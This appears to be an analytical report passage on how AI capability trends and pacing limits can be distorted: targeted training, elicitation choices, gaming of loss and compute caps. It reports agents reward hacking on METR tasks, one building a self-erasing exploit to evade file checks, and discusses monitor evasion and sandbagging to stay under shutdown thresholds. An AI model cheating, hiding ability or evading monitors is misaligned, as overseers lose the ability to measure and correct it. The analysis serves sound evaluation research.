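Avoiding a subject in training can also lower the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but on none of the six that take two to four hours. The fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons. If so, relaxing that policy later would make progress look faster than it was.

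Two of the post's other criticisms failed. One was that METR's S-shaped curve made exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the curve with a different shape and still got an exponential trend. Another commenter had estimated the horizons without assuming any shape and got a similar result, with wider error bars. The author then accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter. The curve only converts a score into a horizon, and how fast the horizon grows depends on when better models arrive.

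The post also suggested that the link between task length and difficulty came mostly from METR's very short tasks. When a commenter reran the analysis without them, the success rate still fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 for the full set. Task length explained less of the variation (51%, down from 83%), but one of METR's authors said this is expected when the range of task lengths is narrower. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the variation, however strong the real relationship was.

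The criticism of the number and topics of the tasks still stands, and that METR author agreed with much of it. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) raises a deeper concern. Any task that software can grade can also be used for training, and companies train heavily on such tasks. To avoid overstating real-world performance, an evaluator would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it took all the new tasks from the same collection. This reduced the influence of any one long task but not the overlap with what companies train for.

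To measure the effect of targeted training, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a company could gain as much on the live site. Even so, the experiment shows that targeted training can double a model's score on one test without making the model much better in general.

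Comparing METR's 50% and 80% time horizons offers a partial check for targeted training. METR calculates both from the same curve, so solving more of the hardest tasks can raise the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon in METR's original paper, and about eight times as long for the best public models in early 2026. Targeted training on long tasks could have increased the ratio, but so could noise, because the suite contained few long tasks.

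### Choosing what an index contains

An index such as the ECI is harder to raise through a single test, so the choice of tests matters more. Suppose a model's results on ten benchmarks have a standard deviation of three ECI points around its overall capability. If the company publishes only the best five, their average is about 2.2 points too high. That is equivalent to nearly half a doubling of METR's time horizon, at the rate when the index launched. If the company always drops the worst half, all its models gain about the same amount and the slope of its trend doesn't change. The slope steepens if the company becomes more selective over time.

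The choice of measure can decide whether a growth-rate trigger fires. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024, while METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. A trigger set at 1.5 times the earlier pace would have fired on the first measure but not the second. After METR revised its suite, *METR Time Horizons* reported that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6, a ratio of 2.1. On METR's chart, growth was therefore 1.4 or 2.1 times the earlier pace, depending on the edition and the dates.

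Anthropic selects most of the tests in the AECI, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the index overstates Claude's capabilities. This question became more important in November 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's progress over the preceding year had been about twice as fast as in the year before that. Cotra notes that the AECI was the measurement METR could publish, because Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence.

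Claude's uneven abilities are the strongest reason for suspicion. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models score higher on software benchmarks and lower on maths benchmarks than their general ECI would predict. An index with many software tests and little maths would therefore rate Claude higher than the public index does.

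But the advantage in software has been consistent across most generations of Claude, so it raises the scores of old and new models alike and can't produce a bend in the trend. The gap in maths may be narrowing, since the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general ECI. If the AECI contains little maths, it could raise Claude's scores but make its recent progress look slower than it does on the public index, because it would miss some of that catching up.

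Some of Anthropic's published AECI scores are unflattering to its own models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists 142.5 for OpenAI's o1 and 149 for o3, but only 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released between them. An index built to favour Anthropic's models probably wouldn't have produced that order. But these models predate the disputed acceleration, and Anthropic could have changed the mix of tests since.

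METR's time horizon provides an outside comparison for the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the AECI values off Anthropic's chart and fitted them to METR's results for earlier models. The fit predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR later estimated 3.1 hours, about 0.8 doublings less. The AECI may overstate the model's capability, but METR tested an early version, which may have been weaker. The fit also predicted a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, well beyond what METR's suite could measure.

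The acceleration also appears outside Anthropic's index. Commenting on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the public ECI shows Anthropic's slope roughly doubling in late 2025. OpenAI's slope had changed similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, so Anthropic may have gained from the same technique a year later. That would make the acceleration real but weaken the case that AI research assistants caused it. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place on the public index in June 2026 by one point, Anthropic's first lead there in about two years. There is some evidence that the AECI overstates Claude's level, but little that the index produced the acceleration.

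Ordinary mistakes can also affect an index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic confused its two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet and first assigned the reference score of 130 to the newer one. That model scores 133 on the corrected scale. If Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, as the public index does, the mistake turned a 17-point difference into a 20-point one and exaggerated every slope by about 18%. Anthropic's published slope up to Opus 4.6 did fall between the two editions, from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year, though refitting may explain part of the change. The mistake didn't affect the slope ratio.

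Epoch AI revises its index too. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that gives better-justified error estimates. According to Aigazine, an earlier update gave each model its strongest result across all settings. That makes a company's choice of default settings less important, but a model tested in 20 settings has more chances of a lucky high score than one tested in two.

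### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation can change a score as much as a new model can. Better tools let a model recover from errors that would otherwise end a run, and a larger token budget gives it time to do so. Even the choice of processor affected the results of Anthropic's training-speedup test.

METR's formula can be used to estimate how much repeated attempts would lengthen a model's time horizon. If METR counted a task as solved when any one of its six runs succeeded, and the runs were independent, a model with an 11% chance of solving a task on each run would have a 50% chance of being credited with it. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as Kwa and colleagues' results imply, the horizon would be about 11 times as long.

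Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails a task once often fails it every time. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retries could raise its success rate there from about 50% to 67% at most. On the same curve, that would make the horizon about 2.2 times as long. The company also needs to tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy if software can check the answer but hard if someone has to read six reports.

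Tests for dangerous capabilities are especially sensitive to the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a working cyberattack in one attempt. A tester who tries five times will probably see no successes. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and with 300 attempts the chance is 95%. Attackers need only one success and can often check the results automatically. Repeated attempts are less alarming for biological weapons, where each failure uses up materials and weeks of laboratory work.

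A weak test can keep a dangerous model's score below the threshold for action without anyone falsifying a result. To judge how thoroughly a model was tested, outsiders would need to know the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts. They would also need to know whether the testers stopped because the model had stopped improving or because the budget had run out.

Changes in elicitation can make a trend look steeper or flatter. If testers use better tools on each new model but never retest old ones, the trend includes progress in tools as well as in models. If better tools added 0.25 doublings a year, a true rate of 3.0 doublings a year would appear as 3.25. This may be appropriate for forecasting what people will be able to do with AI, since they will have the better tools too. But if a rule depends on whether AI research has sped up, the trend mixes the effects of better models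 and better tools.

A fixed token limit has the opposite effect. It rarely matters on a one-hour task but may cut off a model halfway through a 20-hour one, so it lowers the newest models' results the most. In the earlier eight-model example, a limit that took one doubling off the last model's result alone would lower the slope from 3.0 to 2.67 doublings a year. The company could still truthfully say it tested every model under identical conditions.

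### Successes that came from cheating

Even a thorough test needs a rule for scoring runs in which the model succeeds by cheating. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR found that agents had cheated in at least 16% of their apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one agent that designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, so that checks on the files would miss it.

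Suppose a model appears to succeed on half the tasks of a given length, but 16% of those successes came from cheating. Its success rate without cheating is 42%, and the time horizon formula then gives a horizon about 31% shorter. Counting the cheating as success would overstate the horizon by about half a doubling. The 16% comes from the longest tasks, so the error would be smaller for models whose horizons are well below eight hours. It would be larger if METR missed some of the cheating.

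OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, is an extreme case. It sometimes used early submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives three estimates of the model's time horizon.

| Treatment of the flagged attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
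|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest, or about 19 months of progress at METR's rate. If the last model in the eight-model example moved up by that much, the slope would rise from 3.0 to 4.5 doublings a year. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, which fits the lowest estimate best.

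METR's standard method can also understate a model's ability, because it counts every attempt that involves cheating as a failure, even though the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. A developer could therefore raise a model's measured horizon by training it not to cheat, without making it more capable, and outsiders might mistake the change for faster progress. The test's wording and scaffolding can also affect the result, because they influence how often models cheat.

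Unlike the other distortions, cheating can happen without the company intending it. Training rewards models for passing tests, and some learn to pass in ways that nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that studies AI risk, cites METR's observation that reward hacking became increasingly evident in early and mid 2025. The company still decides how carefully to look for cheating in results it would like to publish.

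### Constant and growing bias

A bias changes a trend's slope only if the bias changes over time. If a model's true capability rises by $b$ points a year and the bias rises by $g$ points a year, the chart shows a slope of $b+g$. A constant bias ($g=0$) doesn't change the slope, but it still changes the date when the line crosses a fixed level.

According to ErnestScribbler, including people's failed attempts in METR's human timings would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, or 0.36 to 0.56 doublings. Most of that increase is common to all models, so only the difference of about 0.2 doublings could change the slope of the trend. METR similarly argues in its note that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope of the long-run trend. The note also includes a concern from METR's Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the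 longer tasks could distort the acceleration in 2025, because most of those tasks have no human timings and only the newest models can solve them.

| Practice | Direction | How the bias changes | Effect on slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the same number of variants every time | Up | Roughly constant | Little |
| Using an index that favours one company's lasting strengths | Up | Roughly constant | Little |
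| Training more on the tested skills each year | Up | Grows until scores near the maximum | Steeper, then flatter |
| Improving the tools without retesting old models | Up | Grows | Steeper |
| Keeping one token limit as tasks get longer | Down | Grows | Flatter |
| Counting cheating as success while cheating spreads | Up | Grows | Steeper |
| Counting cheating as failure while cheating spreads | Down | Grows | Flatter |

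The effect of a bias on a growth-rate trigger depends on the bias's timing as well as its size. Suppose true progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. If an upward bias has grown by 5 points a year throughout, the measured rates are 20 and 35, and the slope ratio drops from 2 to 1.75, which can hide the doubling. If true progress instead stays at 15 points a year and the same bias starts to grow only after the break date, the measured rate rises from 15 to 20, and the ratio is 1.33 even though true progress has not accelerated.

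Most upward biases eventually stop growing, because scores can't exceed 100% and testing extra variants yields smaller and smaller gains from luck. This levelling off also distorts the measured trend. Suppose true progress is 13.6 points a year and better preparation for the tests adds 3 more in the first year, so measured progress is 16.6 points. If preparation then adds nothing further while true progress speeds up to 16.6 points a year, the measured pace stays the same despite a real acceleration of 22%.

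## Staying under a fixed limit on training loss or computing power

A company that wants customers has little reason to make its models look weak. A cap, meaning a value that developers agree not to cross, gives it a reason, because it can keep improving its models as long as the measured number stays within the limit. OpenAI has proposed a cap based on pretraining loss, and lawmakers already impose duties on developers whose training compute passes a fixed amount. Customers don't choose products by either number, so a company can make either one look less impressive without losing sales.

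### OpenAI's loss figures and the proposed limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a model to compress (or equivalently, to predict) a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly make use of the result. If so, pretraining loss could indicate new abilities before anyone has a test for them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the debate, mentions two practical advantages of loss: it doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

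GPT-4o had a log-perplexity of 0.904 on OpenAI's held-out code. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, had 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month had 0.732. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct token was therefore about 40% for GPT-4o, 47% for Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse, and models to get better at noticing tests. Developers would therefore commit not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The post doesn't say who would judge whether a company had complied, and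 OpenAI staff replied to critics that it wasn't a specific proposal.

How soon such a limit would matter depends on which trend one extends. OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at its 2026 pace, but about a year and a half at its earlier pace.

### How much faster loss is falling

Those two rates come from Cotra and Denain, who left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines joined at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. The steeper line is fitted to less than a year of models, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's slope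 ratios in April.

METR also found no matching break in the ECI or its own METR Capability Index, although it would expect one if loss at least partly tracks intelligence. Three METR staff suggested an explanation in a research note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering, and both indexes allow flexible use of those tokens. Capability could then have risen steadily while its main source shifted from better reasoning to better pretraining. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports. It fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

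The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. According to Ivanov in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ord's concern is that OpenAI measures loss on code and that recent models train with more focus on code. Their loss on code could then fall quickly even if their prediction of other text improved slowly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, likewise lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers can still improve.

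OpenAI had a good reason to use its own code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes quoting OpenAI staff, the company knows its internal codebase isn't available elsewhere, so a model can't have memorised it. But OpenAI acknowledges that the dataset is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly across open-weight models, which anyone can download. This correlation weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than the developers of those models did. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same series for ordinary prose.

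A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could also distort the series. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the loss per token rises, which would make early progress look too slow and the later break look too sharp.

Even if the break is real, AI-driven research may not have caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, neither of METR's slopes is a good guide to future progress. The loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year between GPT-4o and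 GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about seven months.

Anthropic's series, which Kaplan published on 4 December in reply to Pachocki, gives this explanation some support. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Its best internal model reached 0.225 in November, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier rate. The speed-up is smaller if the analyst counts only released models.

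### Gains that loss doesn't measure

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. The figures in 机器之心's account show how large those gains can be.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
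| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The Claude and GPT losses come from different text and aren't comparable.)

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The Claude models gained 10.5 points in eight months with no visible change in loss, so a cap on loss wouldn't have slowed their progress. That rate is nearly 16 points a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's average of 13.6 up to Opus 4.6.

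One could reasonably reply that loss measures a model's potential. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, because doing this on a large new model takes a lot of testing, data and time. Under commercial pressure, the company put the effort into a smaller model. But a developer can go back to a better base model later. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, according to Mowshowitz, yet is much more capable. A cap would limit the base models available for such improvements, even if it sometimes stopped the weaker of two finished models first.

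Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted

$$\text{ECI} = a - b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{time}$$

after adjusting loss for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient $c$ gives the yearly gain for models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. So progress at a fixed loss ran at 52% of the full pace, with an interval of 35% to 75%, and Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

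However, developers weren't working under a cap when they released these models. Under a cap, companies would move people and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so more than half of the progress might continue. But reinforcement learning might yield less and less if the base model never improves. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

It is also unclear how much a given drop in loss matters. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and nobody knows how low this floor is. For OpenAI's code, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove 24% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 10% if it were 0.40. Pachocki himself says the unknown floor is a difficulty with his proposal.

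### Making the number worse but not the model

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could raise its model's loss with very little sacrifice. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, use a method such as text diffusion that doesn't predict one token at a time, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. None of these changes need weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Lowering a general capability score is harder, because the developer would have to make its product worse or report false results, which an auditor has a better chance of catching.

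The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a very capable model could work without ever using the letter Z. Loss averages $-\ln p$ over the tokens in the text, so if the model gave zero probability to even one token containing a Z, its loss and perplexity would both be infinite and it would pass any cap.

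Auditors would spot an infinite loss immediately, but a small increase would be harder to notice. If a model reserves 3% of its probability for a token that never occurs in the test text, every correct token gets 97% of its original probability, which adds $-\ln 0.97$, or about 0.03, to the loss. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, that would hide over two months of progress. When the company uses the model, it can delete the extra token and rescale the other probabilities, which restores the original predictions exactly.

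Changing the tokenizer could have a similar effect if the limit applies to loss per token. If a model with a loss of 0.68 switched to a tokenizer that produces 5% fewer tokens, its loss would rise to about 0.716 with equally good predictions, which would bring it back above a minimum of 0.70. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would bring it closer to any fixed limit. This problem is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

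Cases are harder to judge when a company has a sensible technical reason for the change. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in hidden ones, and using training data that worsens the measured loss in ways that are hard to reverse. A developer might do any of these things to produce a better model, with a higher loss on the old test as a side effect. Auditors could read the training code and data, and could give the model some extra training to see whether hidden ability emerges, but they might still disagree about what counts as gaming.

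Opinions differ on how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but considers pretraining loss harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the most blatant tricks. These views are untested, because no cap on loss has ever been in force and nobody has documented a developer inflating its loss.

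### More reinforcement learning on weaker models

The third objection is that developers would work around the cap. If it covers only pretraining, Kaplan expects them to take smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. They might even move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count toward the cap.

Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. A mistake in one environment's reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave, and more intense training strengthens the effect. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

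Anthropic also published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that entered post-training together. The models with stronger pretraining had lower (better) scores: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, so its low misalignment score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. The comparison varies the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it gives some reason to think that better pretraining doesn't make models less aligned, but little evidence about whether extra reinforcement learning does.

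OpenAI has the opposite worry. As a model's loss falls, it can do more tasks without writing out its reasoning, and a monitor can learn less by reading that reasoning. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found this pattern, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He answers that monitors can improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has published a direct test of the trade-off, which would compare models that reach the same capability through different mixes of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

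Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because Pachocki proposed limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of general capability after training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. However, the capability measure in Kaplan's examples is the AECI, which Anthropic controls.

### Progress that builds up behind a limit

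A limit on training loss stops a company from training a better base model, but the company can still research how to train one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's point that developers could look for better training methods while they wait. The unused discoveries form an overhang. If another company or a foreign government steals them, or if the limit ends, capability can jump back close to the trend it would have followed without the limit.

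An overhang also makes the trend line less reliable for forecasters. Suppose a six-month cap interrupts Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 AECI points a year, and progress continues at 52% of its normal pace, as in Ivanov's estimate, while pretraining research carries on as before. The index rises by 3.5 points during the cap instead of 6.8, leaving 3.3 points of progress unused. If the company releases that progress over the next three months, on top of normal progress, the index rises by 6.7 points in that time. That is twice the original pace and nearly four times the pace under the cap, so a growth-rate trigger could fire even though research never sped up.

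Forecasters can make the opposite error while the cap is in force. If a company's research doubled in speed, its published loss would still sit at the limit, and forecasters would see a flat line. They would need other evidence, such as results from small experimental models, to know how far the company could go once the limit ended. If gw is right about OpenAI, the break in 2026 was a natural example, with a sudden release of stored-up research after two flat years.

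Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a simple version of the proposal, in which companies wouldn't train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI builds an overhang. For example, companies can later return computing power they moved away from capability research, or start using models they had held back. A cap on loss builds a smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities would, because post-training can continue. The overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained now, which might not happen if the limit lasts or companies lift it gradually.

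Their other reasons are more political. A first shared standard would give companies something to amend as people found loopholes, and the companies could later add limits on post-training. They admit that the lack of such limits may matter soon, because today's base models might already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They also assume that a reasonable third party would judge compliance.

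Stein-Perlman is less persuaded, and would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and shift effort to alignment and to protecting its models from theft. If the researchers who would have improved the next training run do other work instead, less progress will build up during the delay.

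### Thresholds on training compute

Limits on compute are older, and are based on the idea that bigger training runs make better models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that these limits appeal to regulators because large runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track. Scaling laws also roughly predict how capable a model will be from what goes into training it, which gives governments time to prepare.

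The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations and California's of $10^{26}$ don't forbid anything. A developer that crosses one takes on extra duties, so it still has a reason to stay just below. The usual estimate for a language model's training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. An invented model with 500 billion such parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. It would be far above the European threshold and 10% below the Californian one. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so slightly more than $10^{25}$ operations of these would take the model over.

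Epoch AI gives synthetic data as one reason why training compute is hard to define. Suppose a larger model, with two trillion active parameters, generated 10 trillion of those training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations and brings the total to $1.3 \times 10^{26}$. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include the generation of synthetic data in the total. SB 53's definition doesn't mention it, so a developer would have some room to argue that its model was below the threshold.

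The count leaves out other important inputs. A company may use a great deal of computing power on experiments before the final run, and customers may use a lot more when they let a model reason for longer. The count doesn't reflect better algorithms either. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of four each year (an invented rate), a capability that took $10^{26}$ operations would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ two years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

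Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in both California's law and New York's RAISE Act. It said that many used far fewer, and that some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in any single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Neither law's compute test would therefore automatically identify the most capable models.

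Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its runs small to avoid these laws. Efficient training saves money, and the company volunteered the information. Since June, it has also asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$. But outsiders had overestimated the computing power behind Claude, so their estimates couldn't have revealed a deliberate attempt to stay below the laws' threshold. The word "most" also leaves open that some of the year's models were above it.

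In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the total computing power a company uses to improve AI capabilities. This would slow experiments as well as final training runs, so less algorithmic progress would build up. Companies could try to evade the limit by relabeling capability research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, though they ignore activities that need little computing power. Counting everything a company does would be simplest and hardest to evade, but it would also discourage safety research and outside access to models.

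### Loss and compute compared

| | Limit on pretraining loss | Limit on compute per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest evasion | Worsen the measured predictions and keep the model's abilities | Leave synthetic data or earlier stages out of the count |
| Cost to the company | Close to zero | Low where the rules are vague, high where they are clear |
| When it can be checked | During or after training | Before training starts |
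| What an auditor needs | The model, a shared test text and the training code | Records of chip use and a counting rule |
| Progress it misses | Reinforcement learning | Better algorithms |

Compute is easier to audit because a large run leaves physical evidence in chips and electricity bills. It is also harder to fake, since a company that actually trains with less compute loses some capability unless its methods improve. But methods are improving quickly, so a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability every year. Loss reflects better pretraining methods, so METR staff member Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

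Training loss and compute would be more useful together. Raschka wants to see OpenAI's loss figures plotted against training compute instead of dates. On such a chart, a low loss for a model's compute would show better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. An unusually high loss for a model's compute could come from a failed run, a change of method or an attempt to stay under a cap, so an auditor would know to read that model's training code first.

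## Models that underperform on purpose

A cap on training loss gives a company a reason to make a model's numbers look worse. The model itself could also have a reason to do badly on a test, if a high score would lead its developer to retrain it, restrict it or keep it from release. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It differs from weak elicitation by developers because a sandbagging model could do the task under the same conditions but deliberately fails.

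Most studies examine whether a model can hide a dangerous ability in a single test, which would be enough to defeat a level trigger. Distorting a capability trend takes more than one low score, because a single score shifts the fitted slope only a little and a chart of record-setting models excludes it.

### How hidden ability would change a trend line

Suppose capability is measured by time horizon, which doubles three times a year, and a rule requires new safeguards after six doublings. If the models don't underperform on purpose, they reach that limit after two years.

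Models that knew about the rule could score normally until they got close to the limit and then stay just below it. Forecasters would see an accurate trend for two years, followed by a plateau. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) shows why an AI can benefit from this behaviour. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI agent takes 50 tests of dangerous capability. If its total score reaches a known ceiling, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it, and it can pursue its goals unsupervised for a further period.

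Let $h$ be the agent's total so far and $V$ the reward it expects after release. Let $\beta$ be the extra chance of passing that the most cautious choice gives it, and $\varepsilon$ the most it could gain in the remaining tests by being less cautious. Close to the ceiling, the agent prefers caution if

$$h \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta} - V$$

In one simulation, the ceiling was 1,000 points and $V$ was 7,840. Even a gain of 1,000 points would not be worth lowering the chance of passing by more than about 13 percentage points. The agent's best action scored 78 points per test on average, enough to reach the ceiling on the 13th test. But the agent used that action for only roughly five to ten tests and then mixed in weaker ones, so its total levelled off below 1,000. This plateau occurred within one evaluation, but successive models facing the same ceiling would have the same incentive to stay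 below it.

Models could also lower the slope of the trend by hiding a growing share of their ability. Suppose their true horizon doubled three times a year, but they showed half of it after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The measured horizon would then double only twice a year. Hiding a constant share wouldn't change the slope.

| Time since the first model | True capability (doublings) | Score if models stay below the limit | Score if models hide a growing share |
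|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 years | 9.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 3.25 years, after hiding stops | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9.75 |

When the hiding stops, both series jump by nearly four doublings in three months, about five times the true gain over that period. A growth-rate trigger would fire even though the pace of progress hadn't changed. A level trigger set at six doublings would fire 15 months late in the plateau case and a year late in the other.

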